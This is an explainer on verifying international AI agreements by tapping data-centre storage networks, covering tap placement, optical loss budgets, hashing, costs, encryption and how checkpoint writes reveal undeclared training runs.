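# Detecting undeclared AI training and model loading from storage-network traffic

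## What storage traffic is, and what a verifier wants from it

AI data centres train and run large models on accelerators, which are specialised chips, mostly GPUs. The files that hold the models sit on separate storage systems shared by many servers. Whenever the operator starts a model, saves one in training or restores one after a crash, a very large file crosses a network between the storage and the chips, and this flow is called storage traffic. AI verification is the field that works out how to check whether a company or a state has used its chips as it claims. Researchers in this field have proposed recording storage traffic, or cryptographic fingerprints of it, and comparing the record with what the operator says it was running.

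### One model's path through the data centre

A language model is mostly a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers. Anyone who has copied them, along with a short program that specifies how to multiply them together, has copied the model.

The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fill 800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common accelerator of the last few years, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model will not fit on one chip, or even on the eight chips of a standard server. An operator might cut it into 16 pieces of 50 gigabytes, called shards, and spread them over two servers. To start the model, the servers read the shards from shared storage into accelerator memory.

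Training adds traffic in the other direction, from servers to storage. *AI Server Clusters* (Black, 2026), a Dell engineer's talk on storage networking, divides the storage work of training into loading data to keep the accelerators busy, checkpointing, and restoring. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's state, from which the run can resume after a failure or a pause. Hardware fails often enough in a run on thousands of accelerators that developers wouldn't risk weeks of work without checkpoints. A checkpoint holds the weights and usually the optimizer state, which is the set of running averages that the training algorithm keeps for every parameter. Including the optimizer state makes the checkpoint several times larger than the weights alone. Each accelerator or server writes its own part of the checkpoint, called a shard. After the run, the developer removes the optimizer state,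 leaving the weights file that other servers will later load.

Inference is the use of the finished model, which takes in text and produces text. The software handles text in tokens, pieces of about four characters in English. For every token it computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which it needs again for each later token. The server keeps them in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them for the whole conversation at every step. The cache has mostly stayed inside the server, but Black lists an external KV cache shared by many accelerators as a new development, so some inference data now crosses the network to storage as well.

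The weights, by contrast, can stay in accelerator memory for weeks after they are loaded, and the model can answer millions of requests without the weights being loaded again.

### Three networks

The wiring of an AI data centre falls roughly into three networks. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by nacicankaya last updated in April 2026, gives enough figures to compare them within a scalable unit, a standard block that operators buy and wire together. The unit in the note has 32 servers and 256 accelerators.

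The frontend network connects the data centre to the outside world. It carries users' requests and the model's answers, along with diagnostics, training scripts and administrators' logins. Its traffic volume is tiny. The note estimates that one unit running inference at full capacity produces about 385,000 tokens per second, each taking up 250 bytes including web-service formatting. That is 96 megabytes per second, or 0.77 gigabits per second, though other traffic at a real site would add to it.

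The storage fabric connects the servers to shared storage. The servers read datasets and weights over it and write checkpoints. The same unit has 128 storage ports of 200 gigabits per second each, so the fabric could in principle carry 25.6 terabits per second, but it rarely does. Traffic comes in bursts, when servers load a model or save a checkpoint, and the note assumes that average use is about 6% of capacity.

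The compute fabric connects accelerators so that they can work on one model together. It carries intermediate results: activations, which pass from one part of a model to the next, and gradients, the corrections that accelerators exchange during training. The links from one unit to its neighbours can carry 204.8 terabits per second (8 switches with 64 ports of 400 gigabits per second each), and much more data moves inside the unit.

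These orders of magnitude explain most of the interest in storage. The frontend carries little data, but much of it is sensitive free-form text. The compute fabric carries so much that nacicankaya considers only random sampling practical there. Storage traffic is heavy but intermittent, and consists largely of whole files that somebody saved on purpose and can produce again later. The note therefore ranks the storage fabric second, after the frontend, as a place to put network taps (devices that copy the traffic on a link).

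Some operators depart from this layout and run frontend and storage traffic over shared switches. Black divides the network differently, into a front-end network that includes storage, a "scale-out" network across the whole cluster, and a very fast "scale-up" network within a rack. In Black's account, the next step is to attach storage to the scale-out network, beginning with the most demanding workloads, such as checkpoints and the KV cache.

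That trend complicates a verifier's work, because some of the most informative storage traffic may end up sharing cables with the much larger flow of gradients. It is safer to define the storage fabric by its function than as a particular set of cables, and to establish at each site which cables carry storage traffic.

### The operator, the verifier and the declaration

Verification involves two parties with opposed interests. The operator runs the data centre and declares which models, code and data its accelerators were used for, and when. The verifier checks these declarations and does not trust the operator. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call them the Prover and the Verifier, terms from computer security, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that sets out much of the field's vocabulary. The operator could be a company or, under a treaty, a government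 that answers for the companies on its territory. The verifier could be another government or a third party. Nuclear arms control has used both kinds of verifier. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects many states.

The obvious ways of checking a declaration do not work well. An inspector standing beside a rack of servers learns almost nothing about what they are computing. Testing the company's public products misses anything it never released, and Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest operator might recognise the test and behave well during it. The weights and logs would let an inspector check much of the declaration, but no operator will hand them over. The weights are the most valuable thing it owns, and a rival who got a copy of the file would have the model. The logs are full of customers' data.

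The proposals therefore try to let the verifier check the traffic without seeing the data itself. In the scheme nacicankaya describes, the taps give the verifier only timestamps, addressing information and hashes (short fingerprints that can later confirm what the data was without revealing it), while the operator keeps the data. If the verifier later challenges part of the record, the operator feeds the matching data into a sealed computing cluster, which compares it with the record and outputs little more than a verdict.

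An operator's declaration can be false or incomplete. The verifier can test a false statement, but to find an omission it needs a record that did not come from the operator. The main reason to tap the network is to get such a record.

The note assumes that the operator and the verifier are both "cooperative but covert adversaries" with the skills of the most capable state hackers. A covert adversary cheats if it expects to get away with it and otherwise appears to comply. The operator will use any gap it can find, but it lets the verifier install taps and answers its challenges, because refusing would give it away. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal as a violation in itself. The verifier, in turn, may try to steal weights through its own equipment.

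Under this assumption, a check does not have to succeed every time. If each load of an undeclared model carries an independent 5% risk of exposure, the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching the operator at least once in 60 loads. If an operator no longer minds exposure and is ready to throw out the inspectors and race ahead, verification can provide a warning, but the response is up to governments.

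### Which goals storage traffic can serve

Baker and colleagues break the job of verification into four goals:

- The declared uses are accurate: the operator really did the training or inference that it describes.
- The declared uses comply with the rules, for example because the model passed a required safety test.
- The declared clusters have no large undeclared uses.
- No large undeclared clusters exist.

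If all four hold, every large use of AI chips complies with the rules, so the breakdown leaves no logical gap. But a cheater needs to defeat only one and will pick the easiest, so the whole regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part.

Storage traffic can help a verifier check that declared uses are accurate and look for undeclared ones. A declared training run should have left checkpoints of plausible sizes in the record at plausible times, and every set of weights in the record should match something the operator declared. Storage traffic has a narrower use in checking compliance with the rules. Fingerprints can link the model that passed a safety test to the one the accelerators loaded, which matters if an operator might submit a tamer model for testing, but they cannot show whether a model is dangerous.

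Storage-network taps cannot detect secret data centres, because verifiers can only install taps at sites they know about. Finding secret sites takes other methods, such as tracking and inspecting chips, or ordinary intelligence work.

Baker and colleagues limit their framework to "large-scale" use, meaning what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. They argue that verification below that scale would intrude on smaller computers and need much finer measurements. Their discussion of network taps focuses on data passing between chips, and they think such taps might also allow checks on small deployments of frontier models. Storage taps could do the same, because a complete record would include an 800-gigabyte model load whether the model then ran for a month or an afternoon.

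### An undeclared model and extra use of a declared one

Two kinds of cheating need separating from the start, because storage traffic is useful against one and nearly useless against the other.

An undeclared model is a set of weights that the operator trained or ran on the monitored hardware but did not declare. Suppose an operator declares that 4,096 accelerators, or 16 scalable units, spent October serving model A to customers, but half of them spent two weeks training model B. B's checkpoints went out over the storage fabric, and its weights may have come back later when the operator ran B. None of those files matches anything in the declaration. A secretly fine-tuned copy of A is also an undeclared model, because its weights differ from A's.

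Extra use means running a declared model more than the declaration says, or for other purposes. Suppose the same operator declares that model A wrote five trillion tokens for customers in October. The model actually wrote eight trillion, three trillion of them for a military unit looking for weaknesses in foreign software. The weights were already in the accelerators' memory for legitimate reasons, so the extra work did not require loading them from storage again. In a footnote, nacicankaya concedes that storage taps can help expose an undeclared model but not "covert, additional usage of declared models".

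Which of the two matters more depends on the rule. Under a ban on training new models, an undeclared model is the main offence. But extra use of an existing model can break a rule that restricts what people may do with it, such as a limit on military work.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

Much of the current interest comes from proposals to slow AI development in a way that rivals could check. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a long scenario of this kind, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Larsen's *Plan A* (2026) followed a day later with a list of research still to do. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes the scenario's verification plan as starting with inference-only verification, which means showing that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models. Checks on training that stays within agreed limits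 would come later. Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into the inference-only part.

If all training is banned, the verifier's test is about as simple as it could be. Every set of weights that reaches the accelerators must be on the permitted list, and no new checkpoints should go back to storage. If some training is permitted, the test is harder because the verifier has to tell declared checkpoints from undeclared ones. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, uses network taps as the default way to gather evidence and lists deploying only whitelisted models as a possible goal.

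Diplomacy has moved less far. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on what both governments now call "super intelligence" and to open a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that the dialogue had begun (Sputnik, 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*). This is still far from an agreement to let inspectors into data centres. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and China had rejected American AI leaders' calls for a slowdown shortly before the summit (Abdullahi, 2026, *China Fires Back at AI Slowdown Proposal Ahead of Trump-Xi Meeting*).

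Researchers from the two countries are nonetheless working on verification together. In their joint paper of 24 November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn goals for AI governance into claims that can be checked. They say the available mechanisms vary in maturity, and they call for more research and testing.

No treaty relies on these tools yet. Stock exchanges and regulators already use network taps, and much of the hardware is on sale, but nacicankaya still lists a working prototype among the things to build, starting with a small demonstration on inference alone. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm the shutdown.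 Once verification tools work, they would allow the data centres to be switched back on.

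## Placing the taps and recording the evidence

A traffic record is useful to the verifier only if it is complete. An operator can load an undeclared model through a single untapped cable between a server and a storage system, so the verifier starts with the wiring plan.

### Covering every path to storage

Each server in the 32-server unit has four storage ports, which connect through switches to the storage systems. The verifier could put taps at the server ports, between layers of switches, or at the storage systems. As nacicankaya points out, a tap records only the traffic that crosses its own level of the network. If some of the storage shares a switch with the servers, a tap above that switch misses every file that passes between them. Taps at the server ports avoid this problem. A second set at the storage end would also show traffic that took an unexpected route, since whatever leaves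 one end should arrive at the other.

Files can also reach a server over other networks. Even a management link of one gigabit per second could deliver an 800-gigabyte model in under two hours, so the verifier has to tap such links, cut them, or limit what they carry. Network taps don't cover the drives inside a server, which need separate checks.

Traffic is harder to sort on merged networks. Nokia's *AI Cluster with Backend Frontend and Storage Networks* (2025), a reference design for data-centre builders, includes a "collapsed frontend and storage design" that combines the two networks. A tap on such a network picks up users' requests and file reads on the same cable. The packet headers (the addressing information in front of each piece of data) distinguish the two, but the operator's own software writes them. They are therefore much weaker evidence than a cable's position, which an inspector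 can check by following the cable. The safe course on a merged network is to record everything on the cable. This adds almost no data, because frontend traffic is so light. Recording everything stops being practical if the operator merges storage with the compute fabric instead.

The taps also need people to install and guard them. Gigamon, a maker of monitoring equipment, warns that fitting a tap takes the link down while technicians reconnect the cables, so customers usually install taps during a maintenance window or before the network goes live. Afterwards, someone has to make sure nobody runs a cable around the tap. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* assumes continuous monitoring of the tap cabling and of everyone who enters the building.

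### Passive and active taps

The links between servers and storage are mostly optical fibre, so the verifier can use a simple passive tap. Two glass fibres touch, and a fixed share of the light, perhaps 10%, leaves through the second fibre towards the verifier's equipment. The tap has no processor and adds no delay. It also cannot change the data on the live link, so the operator need not worry that the verifier will insert poisoned data into a training run through the tap.

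An active tap receives the signal, converts it into electrical bits and sends on a fresh copy, so it can clean the traffic as well as record it. Cleaning matters because packet headers contain fields that the sender can fill freely, and a cheater can hide messages in them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes an active tap for the frontend that overwrites these fields with random numbers neither party controls. The tap then releases the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message either.

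That design suits the frontend, where a few smuggled bits might carry the answer to a secret question. On the storage fabric, a cheater has to move a whole model. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cheater can hide about 15 bits per connection in the choice of port number (a field used to distinguish connections). At that rate, moving an 800-gigabyte model would take more than 400 billion connections. Padding, the filler that brings short packets up to a minimum length, offers more room, but a passive tap could at least check that it contains only zeros. nacicankaya also prefers passive taps for storage, mainly because active ones would slow demanding traffic.

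Copper cables, common on runs of a few metres, carry electrical signals rather than light, so an optical splitter cannot tap them. Tapping them requires either a modified switch chip or a device that re-sends the signal, and nacicankaya expects it would take at least a year before manufacturing could start. A verifier would therefore look for an optical stretch on each path and tap there.

### How much light a link can spare

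A splitter takes light from a link that may have little to spare. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB). A loss of 3 dB halves the light and a loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of it, and the losses along a link add up. A link's loss budget is the most it can lose and still work, and this budget has shrunk as speeds have risen. CommScope's *Designing for fiber TAPs* gives a budget of 12.5 dB for the 10-megabit Ethernet of 1982 and 1.5 dB for the 100-gigabit Ethernet of 2010. An ordinary splitter that diverts 30% of the light adds about 2 dB of loss to the live link, according to the maker's figures in NEOX Networks' *PacketRaven Network TAP*, which is more than the entire 100-gigabit budget.

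The verifier therefore needs a splitter that diverts less of the light, and whether even that will work depends on the type of fibre. Single-mode fibre has a core about 9 micrometres wide and carries light along a single path. Multimode fibre has a core of about 50 micrometres, works with cheaper lasers and covers shorter distances.

A common type of 400-gigabit single-mode link has a loss budget of 2.7 dB if its connectors are slightly more reflective than the standard assumes. By nacicankaya's figures, 100 metres of fibre and four connectors use 1.44 dB of that budget. A 90/10 splitter uses at most 0.76 dB more: 0.46 for the diverted light, up to 0.2 for imperfections and 0.1 for the two joints. That leaves 0.5 dB, or 0.74 dB with a 95/5 splitter. Nacicankaya labels both margins marginal, although either splitter is listed as feasible on single-mode links in the note's summary. Multimode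 links can take only the 95/5 splitter, and only if the cables run directly, without patch panels.

Most storage links already use single-mode fibre, and the industry is moving the rest to it. A 90/10 splitter gives the verifier roughly the minimum light that the best published simple receivers need at today's 400-gigabit speeds (between 0.3 dB too little and 2.7 dB to spare, depending on the laser). A 95/5 splitter diverts only half as much light from the link, so the verifier would need a more sensitive type of receiver, which is already on sale. For the coming 1.6-terabit links, nacicankaya thinks amplifiers will probably be essential.

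These sums are for a healthy link, but a large data centre has tens of thousands of links in varying condition. nacicankaya cites a 2025 study of Meta's data centres, by John and others, which measured the weakest light each link received over a day. The readings varied widely, with a long tail of very weak ones, and a tap would push the links in that tail towards failure. nacicankaya infers from this spread that even 0.5 dB of extra loss would measurably raise the failure rate across a fleet, though Meta was not testing taps. The risk worries me less for storage than for the compute fabric, because a server can usually retry a failed file read, while a brief fault in the compute fabric can stall a job on thousands of accelerators.

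Corning sells tap modules for 400-gigabit links, which Crook and Carpenter describe in *Monitoring 400Gb/s transceivers using EDGE™ TAP modules*. How passive splitting performs at these speeds under realistic conditions is still an open question. Amodo Design, a hardware firm, is working on it, and its technical assessment compares kinds of tap by signal loss, reliability and delay. The firm has also graded progress on the 17 pieces of engineering that the tap-based verification in *AI 2040: Plan A* would need. *Fides*, which describes an open-source test version of such a tap, reports that the firm found four active, six not started and seven not on track.

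### Sizes, hashes or full content

If two servers read 800 gigabytes from storage at three in the morning, the verifier could record the event at three levels of detail.

| What the verifier keeps | What it can later prove | Volume per unit per day |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes, times and addresses | A transfer of this size took place between these machines | Small, if summarised per transfer |
| Hashes as well | The data was, or was not, exactly the file the operator later produces | About 0.5 terabytes, at one hash per megabyte |
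| Full content | What the data was, without the operator's help | About 16,600 terabytes |

Transfer sizes and times are enough to disprove an operator's claim that the servers were idle. They cannot distinguish two models of the same design, because the files are the same size, so a secretly fine-tuned copy looks just like the original.

Each hash is 32 bytes long, and changing one bit of the data changes it completely. When the verifier later asks about a transfer, the operator must produce the exact bytes that crossed the cable, because a different file would not match the recorded hash. The *System overview* treats missing data as an outright failure of the check.

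Recording the full content of the traffic would let the verifier search it later for things nobody thought to look for at the time. But it would also give the verifier the operator's weights, which no operator will accept. Even if one did, storing the data would cost too much. At 6% average use, one unit's storage ports carry 192 gigabytes per second. Cankaya and colleagues price a 28-terabyte disk at €500, so the disks for one day would cost nearly €300,000. Within six weeks, the total spent on disks would be about the price of the unit itself.

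The content therefore stays with the operator. Because the same weights and datasets cross the network repeatedly, the operator needs to store only one copy of each file and a log of when the servers read it, which takes much less than 16,600 terabytes a day. But it must keep every version that crossed the cable, including checkpoints it would otherwise delete. nacicankaya suggests that the operator could delete some of these versions once trusted equipment has screened them.

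### Why raw packets make poor evidence

The simplest tap would hash every bit on the cable. Its hashes would be nearly useless, because the operator could not reproduce them.

Network software splits a file into packets and adds several headers to each one. Some header fields count packets, some tell connections apart, and some contain random numbers chosen for security. The receiving software reads the headers, reassembles the file and discards the headers. Months later, even an honest operator would fail the check, because they still have the file but the hash will not match if a single random number is missing. Sending the file again does not help, since the software may split it in different places.

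There are three ways around this. The tap can strip the headers and hash only each packet's payload. This needs a little more logic in the tap, though nacicankaya notes that hardware already does this kind of parsing at full line speed. Storing the headers also works, but by nacicankaya's estimate it roughly triples the storage the verifier needs. Or the operator can use network software that splits data into packets and labels them identically every time. The *System overview* mentions unpublished research in which this worked across several machines.

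Hashing payloads looks like the best choice for storage. However, file-system software wraps its own requests and labels around the file data, so the two parties must agree whether these count as payload. If they do, the operator has to log them.

They must also agree how much data goes into each hash. Cankaya and colleagues describe the extremes for frontend traffic. One hash per packet would fill the verifier's disks, and checking anything against a single monthly hash would require reproducing the whole month's traffic. For storage, one hash per megabyte would give 50,000 hashes for a 50-gigabyte shard. Because the tap does not detect where files begin, some hashes will cover the end of one file and the start of the next, so the operator's manifest has to show which files each hash covers.

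The verifier can also guess the contents of very small pieces. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that someone with a single specialised chip could recover up to about seven tokens of ordinary text from a hash within a month by trying likely combinations. Nobody can guess a megabyte of secret weights that way. But if the file is public, such as an open-weight model or a well-known dataset, the verifier can hash its own copy and look for a match. Some operators might welcome this as an easy way to clear harmless traffic. Those who want to keep their choice of data secret will want the boundaries between hashes placed so that looking up a known file is impractical, as nacicankaya recommends.

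### How the operator checks the verifier's equipment

The verifier's tap receives a copy of the operator's most valuable files, so the operator has to be sure that the tap outputs only hashes. Inspecting the tap's chips is not enough, since a capable state could hide a backdoor that no inspection would find.

A splitter on the fibre that carries hashes from the tap to the verifier gives the operator a copy of every bit sent. The operator hashes its own copy of the traffic and compares the results, so it can see if the tap sends anything except the correct hashes.

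A malicious tap could still hide a message in the timing of the hashes or in a subtle property of the light. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues pass the hashes through a relay that the operator controls, which re-sends them at its own pace. The relay could change the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of its output to the verifier's equipment. Each party can check the other's device without trusting any chip it did not make. They designed this for the frontend, but a storage tap also outputs only hashes, about 6 megabytes of them per second for one unit at one hash per megabyte.

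Timestamps can also hide information, because nobody can check what the last digits of a very precise time should have been. In the *System overview*, the tap therefore sends no timestamps, and both parties record when each hash arrives.

A deliberately wrong hash from a tap can still leak one bit to the verifier, and the operator cannot distinguish it from a fault. The parties would have to agree in advance on a tolerable error rate.

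### Taps on stock exchanges

Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, monitors its Frankfurt network with 60 devices that copy, timestamp and store the traffic. European market rules require timestamped records reliable enough for an audit, and traders have good reason to hide some of their activity. Telephone companies also use taps, for lawful interception. Some network cards approved for NATO secrets use FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, so that a saboteur at the factory cannot know what the chip will do.

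nacicankaya concludes that high-speed capture by "mutually distrustful parties" already exists. I think that goes too far. An exchange runs the taps on its own network, and the traders have to accept its records. Nobody expects the exchange to use its taps to steal the trading firms' software for a foreign government. The exchanges have shown that taps can copy fast traffic completely and reliably. They have not tested the arrangement of splitters and relays in which each party checks the other, and Cankaya and colleagues say their whole design still needs empirical validation. Their own simulation, written in Python, handled about 39 megabits per second.

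### Capacity and cost

A storage tap has to keep up with the traffic, or the record will be incomplete. At 6% average use, the 128 storage ports of one unit carry about 1.5 terabits per second. nacicankaya allows for twice that, so the tap equipment must hash about 3 terabits per second per unit.

The evidence for the 6% figure is thin. It comes from 3FS, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's file system, for which nacicankaya quotes a peak of about 40 gigabytes per second and an average of about 3. These rates fit a single server with one 400-gigabit network card, which can carry 50 gigabytes per second, and 3 is 6% of 50. They cannot be totals for a scalable unit, whose ports could carry 3,200 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek's documentation for 3FS gives the 40 as the peak rate at which servers read the KV cache. So the 6% describes inference at one company, and a cluster that writes large checkpoints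 could have a quite different average.

Sizing the tap to hash data at 12% of full port speed also means that the operator cannot run every port at full speed at once. Suppose all 32 servers restart after a power cut and load 16 copies of the 800-gigabyte model. At full port speed this takes 4 seconds, but the tap needs 33 seconds to hash the 12.8 terabytes. Either the tap needs a very large buffer or the operator has to spread the load over half a minute. Spreading the load seems a small imposition, and the taps can check that the operator respects the limit. Several units could also share one bank of hashing chips, since they will rarely all be busy at once.

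nacicankaya's text puts the cost of storage taps at 0.3 to 0.5% of the data centre, while an appendix says 0.6 to 0.75%. The components, set against a price of $12 million per unit, show where the difference comes from.

| Component, per unit | Cost | Share of $12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six FPGAs at $5,000 | $15,000–30,000 | 0.13–0.25% |
| Receivers for 64 links of 400 gigabits per second | $20,000–30,000 | 0.17–0.25% |
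| **Total where single-mode fibre is in place** | **$35,000–60,000** | **0.3–0.5%** |
| New single-mode transceivers, where needed | about $37,000 | 0.3% |
| **Total with new transceivers** | **$72,000–97,000** | **0.6–0.8%** |

The lower range is right for a site that already has suitable fibre. The appendix gives its higher total for the same case, but the components add up to that total only if the operator also has to replace transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back.

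Even the corrected sum covers only materials, without guards, cameras or sealed enclosures, and it omits the equipment that feeds the output of 64 receivers into a handful of chips. It also seems to count only one direction of traffic. The 400-gigabit links that Crook and Carpenter describe send and receive on separate fibres, so a verifier who wants to see both weight loads and checkpoint writes needs a second set of receivers, for another $20,000 to $30,000. Adding new transceivers as well brings the total to about 1% of the unit's price. If average traffic were twice the assumed 6%, the extra FPGAs would add 0.13 to 0.25%, so cost is unlikely to decide whether anyone builds these taps.

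The supply of parts might limit how quickly storage taps can be installed. About 15 million H100-equivalent chips were in use worldwide when nacicankaya wrote, enough for 58,600 units. Equipping their storage networks would take 176,000 to 352,000 FPGAs, and up to 7.5 million new transceivers if every site needed them. The note's totals are nearly seven times higher because they match the 100 million chips forecast for 2027. Manufacturers shipped more than 20 million fast transceivers in 2024, but they already struggle to meet demand. nacicankaya suggests that storage taps could follow frontend taps over months if the matter were urgent, or over a year otherwise.

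### Recording everything or taking samples

In April, nacicankaya thought it plausible to hash all storage traffic. But the *System overview*, which the same author published in July under the name Naci Cankaya, says that checkpoint traffic on the storage fabric will probably need random sampling because of its very high bandwidth.

The difference matters a lot for short events. An undeclared 800-gigabyte model can load through eight ports at full speed in 4 seconds. A sampler that watches one of the 128 ports at random each second has about a 23% chance of catching any of that load. If the load takes 40 seconds, the chance rises to 92%. The sampler is almost certain to catch a training run that writes a hundred checkpoints, each as large as that model. Sampling would therefore work well for detecting secret training but poorly for detecting a single fast load of a finished model.

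On the April figures, hashing capacity is sufficient. Twelve parallel hashing circuits can process about 410 gigabits per second and, with the header-reading logic, fill less than a quarter of one mid-range FPGA. Two such chips have enough logic for 3 terabits per second, and the estimate allows for three to six chips. Optical losses and the poor evidence on real traffic are stronger reasons for caution. I would plan to hash everything and sample only at sites where measurements show that the taps cannot keep up. Sampling also does little to reduce the operator's burden, because the operator must still keep all the data, not knowing which part the verifier will ask about.

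### Encrypted storage traffic

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. nacicankaya believes that most frontier AI computing still runs on unencrypted internal networks. But Nvidia is moving towards encryption, including on the storage fabric, using the data-processing cards that connect servers to that fabric.

A tap on an encrypted link can still record how much data moved, when, and between which machines. Encryption barely changes the amount of data, so 800 gigabytes remains about 800 gigabytes. The tap can also hash the encrypted data, but what those hashes can be used to prove later depends on who holds the encryption keys.

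The server's owner usually encrypts this traffic. Two machines agree on a temporary session key, use it for one connection and then discard it. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the operator save these keys along with its records. Once a session ends, the operator can feed its key into the sealed checking cluster without endangering live traffic. The check then works much as before, except that the verifier can no longer see for itself that today's load was the same model as yesterday's, because the same file encrypted with two different keys gives two different sets of hashes.

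Trusted execution environments are harder to deal with. These protected areas of a chip hide data even from the machine's owner, so customers can rent computers without having to trust the owner. The chip creates the session keys and never reveals them. When it discards a key, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can recover it, so even an honest operator can no longer show what crossed the cable. An active tap could sit in the middle of the connection and decrypt the traffic as it passes, but this adds complexity and some delay. Alternatively, the protected chip could check compliance with the rules itself, but the verifier would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which a rival government may refuse to do.

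For these systems, nacicankaya suggests leaving the tapped links unencrypted and relying on the guarded building and the sealed checking cluster to protect the data. The operator would give up some protection against its own staff. The parties have to settle the arrangement before the taps start recording, because nobody can recover a discarded key.

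## Recognising a training run from its checkpoint writes

A training run saves its state repeatedly, and each save is several times larger than the finished model. Storage taps therefore record a series of very large writes at fairly steady intervals. A verifier can estimate the model's size from the sizes and times of these writes alone, before the operator has to produce any data.

### How many servers save one checkpoint

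A large run keeps several identical copies of the sharded model, called replicas, which learn from different batches of data and then apply the same update. Gossman, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns*, describe how current software saves such a model. Each process, usually one per accelerator, handles its own part:

1. It separates the large arrays of numbers from small items, such as the state of the random-number generator, and packs the small items into a string of bytes.
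2. It copies the arrays from accelerator memory into the server's ordinary memory.
3. It writes everything to files on slower storage while training continues.
4. It writes headers that record where each array sits in its file.

Training barely has to pause while a checkpoint is saved. The weights and optimizer state change only during a short update at the end of each training step, so *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) copies them out during the rest of the step.

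One checkpoint can consist of hundreds or thousands of files, from a few megabytes to several gigabytes each, and a later job needs an index to put them together. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that ByteDance runs on tens of thousands of GPUs. The system records the position of every piece of the checkpoint in one global index file. The checkpoint is complete only when the slowest process has finished.

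Restoring a checkpoint reverses the order. All the processes read in parallel, each starting with the headers and then fetching its arrays. The number of machines may have changed since the save, for example because the operator removed faulty ones. Wan and colleagues give an example in which six workers load eight saved files. The pieces read back over the network can therefore differ from the pieces written, so a verifier should compare totals.

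### What a save looks like on the network

*Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025) analyses more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 training runs, each on more than 1,024 GPUs. Lockwood works for VAST Data, whose storage systems serve many large training clusters. VAST can see only what reaches its storage, not what happens on the accelerators, so Lockwood had almost the same view of training as a verifier with storage taps would.

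A checkpoint save appears as a burst of writes from many servers at about the same time. Its total size hardly changes from one save to the next, because the number of parameters stays the same throughout a run. In one run of about 800 billion parameters, new checkpoints arrived every 40 minutes and took a median of 3.6 minutes to write.

The burst can be almost invisible on a single cable. Suppose 4,000 servers with four storage ports each write a 14-terabyte checkpoint at a combined 100 gigabytes per second. Each port carries 875 megabytes over 140 seconds, which uses 0.025% of its capacity. Because the replicas are identical, the software may instead have only one replica's servers write the checkpoint. If that replica has 64 servers, each port carries 55 gigabytes and the burst is easier to see. In either case the verifier has to add up the traffic on many ports, which is another reason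 to tap all of them.

Software can then look for the interval. *Capturing Periodic I/O Using Frequency Techniques* (Tarraf, Bandet and colleagues, 2023) treats the rate of reading or writing as a signal and uses a Fourier transform to break it into regular waves. If one wave's contribution is at least three standard deviations above the average, its period is the likely time between bursts. The method had a mean error below 11%. In one demonstration, a benchmark program with 9,216 processes ran eight rounds of input and output in 13 minutes, and the method found a period of 112 seconds. Eight saves at half-hour intervals would take four hours, so a run that lasts weeks gives the verifier ample data.

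The servers may also read the whole checkpoint back after a crash, but most large checkpoint reads have other causes. Over six months, Wan and colleagues counted 1,870 cases where pre-training resumed on a different arrangement of machines, 13,080 where a checkpoint moved to another stage of training, and 19,844 where a job loaded one to test the model's quality. So a different group of servers often reads a checkpoint after it is saved, even when nothing has failed.

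### Estimating the model's size from the bytes written

Most developers store finished weights as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. The training state holds more. The common optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, and the software keeps a more precise copy of the weights so that small updates do not get lost in rounding. Each of these three items is a 32-bit number of 4 bytes. The total per parameter is

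2 (weights) + 4 (precise copy) + 4 + 4 (two averages) = 14 bytes.

Measurements agree with this calculation. Maurya and colleagues report sizes for three Llama 2 models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The models' full checkpoints are 6.9 to 7.3 times as large as their weights, close to the calculated ratio of 7 (14 divided by 2).

MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, uses checkpoints of 105 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model, 912 gigabytes for 70 billion and 5.29 terabytes for 405 billion. Each works out to about 13 bytes per parameter. However, the benchmark reports speeds in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than decimal gigabytes. If the checkpoint sizes use the same unit, each works out to about 14 bytes per parameter. This uncertainty affects only comparisons with published figures, because taps count individual bytes.

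Such comparisons also need care for the largest models. MLCommons lists a checkpoint size of 15 terabytes for its trillion-parameter model, while Wilson and De Salvador's (2026) slides, *The MLPerf Storage Benchmark and Lustre*, list 18. If the model follows Llama's design, the layer sizes on the slides add up to nearly 1.2 trillion parameters, so "1T" is rounded down.

The verifier estimates a model's size by dividing the bytes in one save by the bytes per parameter. The estimate depends on what the operator's software saves.

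| What the save contains | Bytes per parameter | Save for 1 trillion parameters | Model implied by a 14 TB save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights only | 2 | 2 TB | 7 trillion |
| Compact low-precision training state | 8 | 8 TB | 1.75 trillion |
| Precise copy and two averages | 12 | 12 TB | 1.17 trillion |
| The same plus 16-bit weights | 14 | 14 TB | 1 trillion |
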